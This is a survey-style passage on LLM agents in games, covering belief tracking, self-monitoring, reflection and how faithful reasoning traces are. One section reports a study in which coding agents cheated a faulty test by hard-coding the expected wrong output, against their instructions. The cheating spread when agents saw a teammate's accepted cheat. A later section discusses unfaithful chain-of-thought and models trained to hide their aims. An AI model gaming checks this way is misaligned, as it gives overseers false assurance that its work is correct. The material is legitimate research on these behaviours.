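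Predicting the other player's move can help an agent only if its best action depends on that move. In a further experiment, 195 people played this coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. People scored more when GPT-4 used the step in the coordination game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting scores more in any single round whatever the other player does. When the researchers told GPT-4 that another partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which scored the most points.

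*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, relates GPT-4's failure to a more general gap between knowing and doing. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which tested later models on a similar repeated game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o reached a moderate level, and Llama 3.1 405B stayed largely uncoordinated. Those models played against other language-model agents rather than a fixed alternating partner, so the result doesn't show whether they would need the prediction step.

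Trencsenyi and colleagues tested how much structure of this kind helps an agent imitate people in the two-player beauty contest. They compared 25 agents, 24 built on Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one on a standard economic model of learning. Half of the 24 picked a number in one step, while the other half wrote a belief about the opponent in one call and picked a number in the next. Each of the 24 had no profile, a short one or a full biography, and half also had to answer three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what should a person like me do here?

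Adding structure to the prompts did not reliably make the agents behave more like people. The most elaborate Haiku agent matched people's average level of reasoning to within 0.02 levels, but Sonnet moved further from people with more structure. A Haiku agent that wrote down a belief but had no profile and no questions came closest to the whole spread of people's guesses. The most elaborate design used nearly nine times as many input tokens as the simplest. When the allowed numbers changed to 100–200, agents that wrote a belief first gave fewer valid answers.

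The belief step also seems to have made Sonnet worse at the game, in which a guess of 0 can't lose. With the three questions and no profile, the one-step agent guessed 0 in 52 of 100 games and the two-step agent in 8. The two-step agent guessed 0 less often in five of the six Sonnet designs. A plausible reason is that the agent responds to the prediction it has written down, even though the best move in this game requires none.

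### Acting from a summary

In a partly hidden environment, an agent can observe only some of the facts that matter. Its belief state is the probability it should give to each possible state of the environment after everything it has done and observed:

b(s) = P(the state is s | all past actions and observations)

An agent with the correct belief state can forget its history and still act optimally, provided one of its hypotheses is right. In the two-type game, odds of 4/3 then contain everything useful about the moves A, A, B. If the opponent is instead alternating, an agent that keeps only the odds can't discover this, because the odds don't record the order of the moves.

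Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, replaced the probabilities with a summary in ordinary language. Their scaffold repeats three steps:

1. The model reads the rules and its current summary, and chooses an action.
2. The environment responds.
3. In a separate call, the model reads the rules, the old summary, its action and the response, and writes a new summary. The scaffold then discards everything except the rules and the new summary.

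In one game of Wordle, where the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, the secret word was GUARD. The summary listed C, O, N and Y as excluded and R as present, though not in second place. DeepSeek R1 guessed STARE and learned that only A and R were correct, and that both were in the right places. Its new summary added S, T and E to the excluded letters and fixed A in third place and R in fourth. The model did all the inference, while the scaffold only prevented it from carrying forward anything but the summary.

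Lidayan and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in five games, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. By step 20, the summaries were on average 21% as long as the full history for V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini, which copied out every answer in Twenty Questions. But the models often did worse with the summaries than with the full history. The largest drops in success were 58% for R1, 50% for V3 and 17% for Gemini.

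Mistakes in a summary are harmful because the model can no longer check them. In Mastermind, the player guesses a four-digit code and learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are present but misplaced. In one game the code was 4518, and R1's summary had correctly narrowed the options to 12. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and none were misplaced, which left 4518, 4527 and 4537. But when R1 updated its summary, it used feedback from an earlier guess it had never made, and wrongly ruled out 4518. Lidayan and colleagues found that models correct themselves when later feedback contradicts the summary, but by then they have wasted turns they may need.

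In a third version, R1 had both its summary and the full history. It often ignored the summary and worked out its belief again from the history. An agent therefore doesn't necessarily act on the belief it writes down, unless the scaffold withholds the history. In games where R1 did equally well with or without the history, it used 24% fewer reasoning tokens per step with the summary alone, even though the scaffold called it twice.

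Training closed much of the performance gap. Lidayan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a three-character version of Wordle, rewarding a summary when it implied exactly the right set of possible characters in each position. The model made 9.0 wrong guesses per game on average, compared with 10.8 when they rewarded only the final result and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history. Code calculated the correct sets during training, but the trained model updated its summaries by itself.

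That reward requires a game in which code can calculate the correct belief. For a programming task with a simulated user, the researchers instead rewarded summaries from which the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply. The benefit was much smaller. The trained model's programs passed 48% of tests, compared with 46% without this reward and 52% with the full history.

### Following a given updating rule

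A prompt can also specify how the model should update. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, did this to simulate people who don't follow Bayes' rule. Besides Bayes' rule itself, their prompts described several distorted versions, including these two:

Grether's rule: new odds = (old odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

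mixing rule: new belief = χ × reference belief + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

The agent that updates at half strength in the two-type game follows Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = 0.5. After A, A, B, its belief in type S is 0.54. The mixing rule gives the same figure if χ is 0.5 and the reference belief is the original 50%. The two rules give different figures when the evidence is stronger. After five As, the belief is 0.85 under Grether's rule and 0.73 under the mixing rule, compared with 0.97 under Bayes' rule.

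The models played the court in criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. They read the evidence in three instalments and decided after each one whether to convict. The prompt supplied the rule, but the models still had to judge how strongly each piece of testimony pointed to guilt and then do the arithmetic. The table gives conviction rates after the first instalment, when the court had heard either the evidence most favourable to the prosecution or the least favourable.

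| Model | Bayes' rule: most favourable | Bayes' rule: least favourable | Mixing rule: most favourable | Mixing rule: least favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.0% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5% | 56.1% | 97.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 9.0% |

The mixing rule should make a court react less to the evidence, and with GPT-5 the difference between the two conditions did shrink, from 65 points to 24. With the small Llama it doubled, from 16 points to 32. Cheng and colleagues conclude that only large models can imitate the rules. But the difference also grew with GPT-OSS-120B, so size isn't the whole explanation.

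None of the models fully followed Bayes' rule, even when the prompt told them to. Cheng and colleagues report that all six convicted more often when the prosecution's best evidence came first. The third round is the clean test of this, because only then have both courts heard the same evidence. The researchers also say the models violated the rule when conviction rates fell sharply after weak evidence followed strong evidence, but a fall can be correct if the later evidence favours the defendant. A model that violates the rule may have misjudged the testimony, miscalculated or ignored the rule, and we can't tell which from the conviction rate.

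Training on the rules worked better than prompting for small models. Cheng and colleagues trained three such models by rewarding beliefs close to those the specified rule required, using trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The average error fell from 0.26 to 0.19 in tests with extreme settings of the rules. Only some of those settings lay outside the range used in training. An error of 19 percentage points is still large for a model that is supposed to be following a formula.

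### Asking code for the belief

A program can do all the belief updating for the language model. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) describes a program that tracks what the agent has seen and where each missing object could be. Before acting, the agent can ask it questions such as "where is the egg?" In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the program starts with equal probabilities for all the places an object might be. If there are five places and the agent finds two of them empty, the probability for each of the other three rises from 20% to 33%. The model only decides when to ask and what to do with the answer.

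Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ALFWorld, in a game of school science experiments and in a grid world where the agent sees only what is in front of it. They also tried a tool that warns the agent when an action is impossible. Every agent did better with both access to beliefs and the warnings than with neither. Sonnet gained little in the first two games, which it had nearly mastered already, but access to beliefs helped it substantially in the grid world. The warnings made little difference there, probably because Sonnet rarely attempted impossible actions.

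Two comparisons help to explain the gains. In one, the program remembered what the agent had seen but listed no possible locations for missing objects. This helped Llama and Qwen in some settings, but the full belief consistently helped more. In the other, the researchers made some locations much more likely than others and had the program list them in random order without probabilities. Agents with that list eventually completed about as many tasks as agents with the probabilities, but took longer. We would expect this. If there were ten locations, the most likely one would have a 42% chance under the distribution they used. An agent that searched in order of probability would need about 2.9 searches on average, compared with 5.5 for an agent that searched in random order.

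The program also had information that the agent lacked. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without access to the program's belief, it ran out of moves, partly because it searched places where the game never puts eggs. The program's list left those places out because the researchers had built the game's rules into it. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better knowledge of the game rather than better tracking of uncertainty. Giving the unaided agent the same list at the start would help separate the two. Kumar and colleagues say their results show only that accurate beliefs are useful, and they leave open how an agent could learn such beliefs in a less orderly environment.

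### Supplied beliefs in Werewolf

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) best illustrates how hard such gains can be to interpret. In their version of Werewolf, three of nine players are secretly werewolves, who know one another and kill a player each night. By day, everyone talks and votes on whom to exile. The six players on the good side include a seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and a witch, who can poison somebody. All nine players ran on DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model.

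Hand-written code kept a separate set of beliefs for each player, using only what that player could observe. After each claim, vote or death, it changed the log odds of each role:

change in log odds = weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of its source

The researchers chose these numbers by hand, so the result only approximates Bayesian updating. The prompt then listed the most likely werewolves, with an instruction to treat the list as a subjective signal.

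The good side won 20.5% of 200 games without the beliefs and 39.0% when all players had them and the same random seeds were used. The beliefs turned 58 losses into wins and 21 wins into losses, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less certain, because the good side won only 30% of 100 games when Gao and colleagues repeated the condition with beliefs while running more games at once.

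Yet the agents' actions matched the top suspect in the beliefs they received only 21% of the time. This average is misleadingly low because it includes the werewolves, who have no reason to attack their own teammates. The rate was 37% when only the good side received beliefs and 9% when only the werewolves did. Even 37% doesn't prove that the good side used the beliefs, since an agent could suspect the same player after reading the same conversation. The code can calculate beliefs without showing them to the agents, which would provide a natural baseline, but Gao and colleagues give no match rate for that condition.

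The good side's beliefs weren't very informative either. When only that side received them, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with roughly 38% for a random guess.

Surprisingly, the good side won more often when only the werewolves received beliefs (31.3% of 150 games) than when only the good side did (25.3% of 150). This is weak evidence of a real difference, since a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The rise from 20.5%, when neither side had beliefs, to 31.3% is stronger evidence, though it is one of several comparisons. If the two effects simply add up, they account for about 16 of the 18.5 points gained when everyone had beliefs, and most of that comes from the werewolves' prompts. The werewolves may have played worse because their prompts contained a list of suspects headed by their own teammates. They already knew who their teammates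 were, and seeing the list could have led them to talk or vote in revealing ways. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The witch's behaviour fits the idea that beliefs help the good side directly. Witches poisoned seven werewolves in both conditions, but the number of players they poisoned on their own side fell from 22 without beliefs to 4 with them. Even if each of these 18 avoided mistakes had turned a loss into a win, they would explain only about half of the 37 extra wins.

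Gao and colleagues also tried a prompt that pushed agents harder to follow their top suspicion. The good side won 36% of 80 games, compared with 41% under the milder prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that following a belief doesn't help when several suspects are almost equally likely. But the stronger prompt raised the match rate only from 25% to 28%, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if agents did follow their beliefs.

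### Separating the belief from the prompt

The comparison between 20.5% and 39.0% has a flaw that Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They made the prompt without beliefs by removing the beliefs from the full prompt, so it kept a structure built around them. This could have confused the agents and lowered the baseline. Alternatively, any filled-in list of suspects might change how agents talk and vote, whether or not it is accurate.

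Gao and colleagues propose two further conditions. One is a prompt written from the start without any mention of beliefs. The other keeps the belief section but shuffles its contents, so that the probabilities belong to the wrong players. Together, these would distinguish three explanations, which predict roughly the following win rates for the good side:

| Condition | Accurate beliefs help | Any filled-in list helps | Missing beliefs hurt the baseline |
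|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that never mentions beliefs | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Shuffled beliefs | 20% or lower | 39% | 39% |

If more than one explanation is partly true, the results would fall in between. Shuffled beliefs can also mislead an agent, so a third condition should assign every player the same probability. If the good side did worse with shuffled beliefs than with equal ones, the agents must have been using the contents of the beliefs, even if they rarely chose the top suspect. Researchers would need to run these conditions separately for the werewolves and the good side, because the same list may inform one side but distract the other.

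## Self-monitoring, reflection and change of strategy

Tracking beliefs carefully doesn't help an agent whose hypotheses are all wrong, like the one that faced an alternating opponent in the two-type game. To recover, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and play differently. Metacognition covers all three steps, and each can fail while the others work.

It can be hard for an agent to tell from the number of wins that it is wrong about its opponent. For example, an agent that is almost sure the opponent is type T expects B to win about 12 of the next 20 rounds, and B wins 10. Even if the agent were right, B would win 10 or fewer about a quarter of the time. The agent can see the opponent's pattern only if it examines the order of the opponent's moves.

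### The Delegate Game

Asking a model how sure it is would be the simplest test of monitoring, but a model trained on a great deal of human writing about doubt and confidence can give a plausible answer without using any information about its own internal state. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed a method from research on animals, which can decline a hard trial even though they can't describe their confidence.

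In the Delegate Game, a model is given a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions and shows which ones the teammate got right, but not which ones the model did. Suppose the model and its teammate would each answer half of the questions correctly. The team then gets 50% right if the model delegates at random, and 75% if it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong.

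Ackerman first tested each model on the same questions, then measured how strongly a correct answer in that test predicted the model's choice to answer in the game. A model could do well on this measure by recognising questions that are hard for everyone, so Ackerman controlled for topic, length and other visible signs of difficulty. The remaining correlation was statistically significant for many models, but it never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

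Correctness is a poor measure of confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. For models that reveal their output probabilities, Ackerman therefore also measured how widely they spread their probability over the possible answers. This predicted delegation better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. When Ackerman simply asked models for their confidence, their replies usually followed the visible signs of difficulty more closely than their delegation did, and their actual uncertainty less closely. That supports the decision to avoid self-reports. (Claude Opus 4.1's unprompted explanations for delegating, which included made-up scores for itself, would have been no better a guide.)

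Delegating well requires what Liu and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. This differs from calibration. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which questions to delegate.

Most models also made poor use of what they could detect. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models in particular tended to answer questions themselves. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at them.

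Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, shows a model a question it has answered before, says that its answer was wrong without revealing what it was, and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would normally say and avoid it. Any change in wording can alter some answers, so a control prompt says only that the earlier response was lost. The score is

lift = (share changed in the game − share changed in the control) ÷ (1 − share changed in the control)

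If a model changes 20% of its answers in the control and 50% in the game, its lift is 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Random guessing or extra noise could also produce some lift. Of the 12 models and variants that Ackerman could check for this, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

Newer models did better in both games, and all of them date from 2024 or 2025, so 0.3 is unlikely to be the limit for models in late 2026. The results suggest a real but weak ability, as does the partial success of Gemma and Llama at predicting their own internal beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite other studies that found models' confidence judgments much less useful.

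### "Could you be wrong?"

A model may have relevant knowledge that it doesn't use until someone asks for it. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o the title question after it had answered a prompt. In one demonstration, the model had to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words. It gave Sara all the words about home and family and John all the words about work. When Hills asked whether it could be wrong, it said that it had followed gender stereotypes.

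In another case, the model chose the person most at risk of a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ invented by researchers, although one of the options was "I don't know or cannot answer". After the follow-up question, it pointed out that the disorder appeared to be fictional. The model also described the "too much choice" effect, in which people with more options find it harder to choose, without mentioning that a meta-analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect near zero. It mentioned the controversy after the follow-up question.

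Hills ran each case more than ten times and got consistent results. The results show that a short, general question was enough to make the model retrieve the missing information, but not that the model had detected an error. The first answer was open to criticism in every case, so a model that always replies "Yes, I could be wrong" would have passed.

By Bayes' rule, that reply is evidence of an error only if it is more likely after a wrong answer than after a right one. By this standard, GPT-4o's changes of answer on the nursing exam were almost no evidence of an error. A controlled version of Hills's test would also ask the question after correct answers and compare it with a neutral follow-up such as "Can you say more?"

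Hills also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. In one case, the model's answers eventually included the moral bias that earlier researchers had found, along with many others. A long enough list of possible faults will usually include the real one, but the user still has to work out which one it is.

### Reflexion and Hypothetical Minds

In Reflexion, a method that Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, an agent criticizes its own actions in a loop. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as having three components. One acts, another scores the actions, and a third uses the scores to write feedback that the agent reads later. In the two-type game, the agent might see that it lost half its rounds and write a note that the opponent never plays the same move twice in a row. Nothing in this loop tests the note before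 the agent relies on it, so a wrong diagnosis can go into the prompt.

Cross and colleagues built an agent, also called Hypothetical Minds, that does test its diagnoses. It runs on GPT-4 and repeats these steps:

1. The model reads the record of play and proposes a hypothesis about the opponent in ordinary language, such as "it plays whatever beats my last move". It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, so it can refine them.
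2. The model predicts the opponent's next move under each of the leading hypotheses.
3. After the opponent moves, code raises the value of each hypothesis that predicted correctly and lowers the value of the others.
4. When a hypothesis reaches a value of 0.7, the agent bases its plans on it until the value falls below 0.7 again. If no hypothesis qualifies, the agent uses its newest one.

The scoring rule is

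new value = old value + 0.3 × (r − old value)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. Starting from 0, one correct prediction raises the value to 0.3. Three more raise it to 0.51, 0.657 and 0.760, so the hypothesis qualifies after four. A wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.760 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.760) = 0.232. In the long run, a hypothesis that is right a share p of the time has an average value of 2p − 1, so a value of 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy.

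Against the alternating opponent, the value of the hypothesis "it always plays B" would end up swinging between 0.18 and −0.18, while "it alternates" would qualify after four rounds. These values measure how well each hypothesis predicts, regardless of the others, so they can all be low at once, whereas a Bayesian agent's probabilities have to add up to 1.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer games. It beat the other language-model agents, including one based on Reflexion, in most scenarios. In two-player rock-paper-scissors, its rewards stayed around zero or below until a hypothesis qualified, and then rose sharply. Versions that proposed hypotheses without scoring them did worse, because GPT-4 didn't reliably find the right hypothesis by reasoning alone.

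*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with GPT-4o to find out which step fails. The study compared GPT-4o with 218 people who had each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of seven programs. Each program followed its pattern 90% of the time. Four patterns depended on a single previous move, two on whether the program had just won, lost or tied, and the most complex one combined the last result with the program's previous change of move.

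People won 58% to 67% of rounds against the four simple programs, about 40% against the two whose moves depended on earlier results, and 34% against the most complex one, where chance is 33%. The agent won 74% to 77% of rounds against three of the simple programs and struggled about as much as people did against the harder ones. It did worse than chance against a program that copied its opponent's last move, which people beat easily. The agent did beat that program when Llama 3 replaced GPT-4o.

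When the researchers told the agent the true pattern, it won more than 80% of rounds against every program except the most complex one. Letting it choose from a list of all seven patterns worked nearly as well. The agent could therefore test a hypothesis and act on it, but it often failed to think of the right one. Keeping track of more hypotheses hardly helped, and making the model's output more random hurt performance. A hint to watch whether the opponent's behaviour depended on the last result raised the win rates against the two result-based programs to 67% and 72%.

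The threshold may also make the agent lose some rounds. Even a correct hypothesis mispredicts these programs about one time in ten. One wrong prediction lowers even a perfect value of 1 to 0.4, and it takes at least two correct predictions to bring the value back above 0.7. A correct hypothesis would therefore fall below the threshold in at least 19% of rounds. The agent then switches to its newest guess, which may be a different hypothesis.

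### Best responses in code

A program can also revise an agent's strategy before the game starts. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, did this with Llama 2 70B, by now a very old model. Their best-response loop works as follows:

1. The program asks the model for an action many times and treats the frequencies of the answers as a mixed strategy, called level 0.
2. It draws actions from level 0, tells the model that the opponent will probably play them, and collects the model's replies.
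3. It plays the replies against fresh samples from level 0 and records which reply earns the most. It repeats this many times, and each reply's share of the wins becomes its probability at level 1.
4. It runs the same procedure against level 1 to obtain level 2, and so on.

This is level-k reasoning in which code keeps track of the levels. The loop can cycle in rock-paper-scissors. If level 0 mostly plays rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors and level 3 plays rock again. Kempinski and colleagues also tried a version based on fictitious play, which responds to an even mixture of all earlier levels and so should swing less. In classical fictitious play, the average of all past moves approaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. That guarantee doesn't apply to their program because it returns only the latest mixture. Another version calculates a Nash equilibrium among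 the actions collected so far, adds to the collection the model's most common reply to that equilibrium, and repeats.

In auctions and games about dividing resources, the loops found better strategies than the model gave when asked directly or told to reason step by step. These strategies were also harder for opponents to exploit. But the code has access to the payoffs and makes all the comparisons, while the model only suggests actions. In a small game, the code could try every action without the model. The model's suggestions matter more in games like Colonel Blotto, where players can divide troops among battlefields in far too many ways to check.

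These loops change the strategy without monitoring the actual opponent. An agent that used such a loop would start with the same strategy against an alternating opponent as against any other.

### Testing written reflections

A higher score with a reflective scaffold doesn't prove that the reflection caused it. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) gave four open models a module, adapted from Reflexion, that reviews the game so far after every move and writes a suggestion. The table gives each model's median score over three runs, without and then with reflection. In Messenger, the agent has to carry a message to a goal while avoiding an enemy.

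| Model | Two slot machines | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi | Messenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.4 → 37.4 | 17.2 → 16.4 | 0.2 → 0.9 | −0.15 → 0.05 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 34.2 → 31.5 | 16.5 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 0.5 | −0.20 → −0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 41.0 → 34.6 | 18.8 → 20.1 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.40 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7 → 41.5 | 22.2 → 26.8 | 2.0 → 1.0 | 0.10 → 0.40 |

Reflection raised the median in 7 of the 16 cases and lowered it in 9. It helped most often in rock-paper-scissors, where the agent had to adapt to an opponent with a favourite move. It never helped with the slot machines, where counting past rewards is enough. The reflections there included advice against using one machine too often, and in one game Llama 3 8B kept alternating between a machine that paid and one that lost.

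In the Tower of Hanoi, one reflection correctly described a recurring mistake, putting a larger disk on a smaller one, but the behaviour hardly changed. With reflections, 74% of Mistral Nemo's moves were illegal, compared with 79% without them and 70% for a player that moved at random.

Wong and colleagues also combined reflection with rules that evolve from game to game, or with a planner that looks ahead up to three moves. They describe the results as highly variable. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, Llama 3 8B's scores with evolving rules ranged from 12 to 36. But nearly all the scores for these longer prompts are whole numbers, which is very unlikely for averages over many games. Some may be scores from single games, which would exaggerate the variation.

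A more direct test is to damage what the agent has stored and see whether its performance suffers. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four scaffolds that save experience from earlier tasks. Some of the saved text is raw, such as the full record of a successful attempt, and the rest is condensed into general lessons. The researchers emptied these texts, scrambled them or replaced them with irrelevant material, across 13 models and nine environments.

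Damaging the raw records usually lowered success a good deal, while damaging the lessons made little difference. The pattern also held for newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Crowding out by the raw records can't fully explain it, because one of the scaffolds, ReasoningBank, supplies only lessons. On four kinds of website task, removing the lessons made Gemini 2.5 Flash less successful, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols like "%$#&" did almost no harm. Comparing only runs with and without lessons would therefore have overstated how much their content mattered.

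Zhao and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness to experience, but ignoring a vague lesson can be sensible. They found that many lessons were too general to guide an action, and that lessons sometimes turned a success into a failure. On shopping tasks, 79% of such failures by Qwen3-32B occurred because the lesson distracted the agent from its goal. In some question-answering tasks, damaging the raw records also made little difference, probably because the model already knew enough to answer. The main measure was task success, so a lesson that changed the agent's actions but not the outcome would have looked unused.

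Written text can guide an agent in other cases. The rock-paper-scissors agent won far more often when researchers gave it the right hypothesis, and the Wordle agents in *ABBEL* could play from a summary alone. The hypothesis and the summaries contained specific information about the current game, whereas a condensed lesson is general advice from a different task.

### Copying a teammate's cheating

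Agents can also change strategy after seeing what another agent has done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with programming problems. One test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told agents not to treat test inputs specially, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the problem, or cheat by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

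In most of the experiments, agents could also open a record that showed their teammates' code and usually labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". About 80% of the 20,111 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of these Luna agents, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat.

Judged by the score alone, this is a successful change of strategy, since the agents found something that passed where honest code failed. Vaid suggests two explanations. Acceptance may act as permission, much as people break a rule more readily after seeing others break it with approval. Or the record may simply supply a method that works. Results from three of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna, help to separate these explanations:

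| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| A statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no statement | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with the "accepted" label and the statement | 81 of 84 (96%) |

With an empty record, the odds of cheating were 4 to 64. The statement alone multiplied them by about 13, and the example alone by about 29. If the two effects were independent, the odds with both would be about 23 to 1, a 96% chance of cheating, which is what Vaid observed. The experiments used slightly different sets of problems, so the close match is partly luck. Still, information about acceptance and the example both seem to matter, and neither accounts for the other's effect.

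Other results support the idea of permission. Cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record also included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and a penalty for the cheater. In Llama 3.1 8B, Vaid used a probe for permission to cheat, scaled so that 0 meant working alone and 1 meant that the prompt allowed cheating. The score was 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after the same cheat without labels, though the margins of error overlap.

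But most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, which should have discouraged them if they were learning what their group approves of. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its verdicts also cheated. Some of these agents might have cheated without an example, because labelled records usually came with the statement about acceptance.

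Who had cheated and what the cheater said also mattered surprisingly little. Agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when it appeared in the record as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. A chat message in which the cheater recommended the approach had no effect, but warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

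Imitation alone doesn't explain the cheating, however. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copied code, every agent that cheated had written its own code. Some agents also cheated when they had no cheating to imitate. Of those that saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The agents seem to have learned what the checker rewards and how to get it, and to have given this more weight than the rule in their instructions.

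Whether an agent acts on that information depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw cheats being accepted, but it never cheated and reported the faulty test every time.

The change of strategy was also fairly short-lived. On a new problem with an empty record later in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. As in the memory experiments, the full history affected behaviour much more than a summary did. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. If they had adopted a new norm, at least some should have kept cheating.

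## How far stated reasoning explains a choice

Researchers often infer an agent's strategy from its reasoning trace. In the money request game, for example, o3-mini wrote that it would ask for 15 shekels because this was the lowest of several equally good requests. That may be why it asked for 15, but the model could also have leaned towards 15 from the start and written a justification to fit.

A trace is plausible if a reader would accept it as a good reason for the answer. It contributes to the answer if the model would have answered differently without it. It is faithful if it identifies what actually caused the choice. A trace can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose an agent in the two-type game has a bias towards the letter A. It sees A, A, B, writes out odds of 4/3 for type S and plays A, as it would have done anyway. The trace is plausible, but it didn't contribute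 to the choice or identify its cause. Now suppose the agent sees A, B, B, and the bias makes it misread the moves as A, A, B. The calculation leads it to play A when it should play B, so the trace contributed to the choice, but it isn't faithful because it leaves out the bias that caused the misreading. If an agent plays A at once and then writes "I tend to pick A", the trace is faithful but didn't contribute to the choice.

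People also can give reasons for a choice that leave out something that influenced it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it.

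Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that we can fairly expect more of models than of people, both because researchers can inspect a network's activity and because training can teach a model to hide its aims. They break faithfulness into four conditions. First, changing a written step should be able to change the answer. Second, the answer should depend on the written reasoning, not on some hidden factor. Third, the written reasoning should disclose every important cause, though not every computation. Fourth, the reasoning should be sound. This last condition seems out of place, because an agent that misreads the record and writes down its misreading has given a faithful account of a bad inference. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly, but they still count soundness as necessary.

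### Planted hints

The most common test of faithfulness plants a cause that the researcher controls:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 traces. Its disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. But some of the switches may be due to chance, since models don't always give the same answer twice. If each question has four options, two are neither the original answer nor the hinted one. If the model moved to one of those two on 12 questions, it probably moved to the hinted option by chance on about 6. That leaves about 34 switches caused by the hint. If all 10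 mentions are among these, the corrected rate is 10/34, or about 29%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their explanations included detailed justifications for the wrong answers but no mention of the position.

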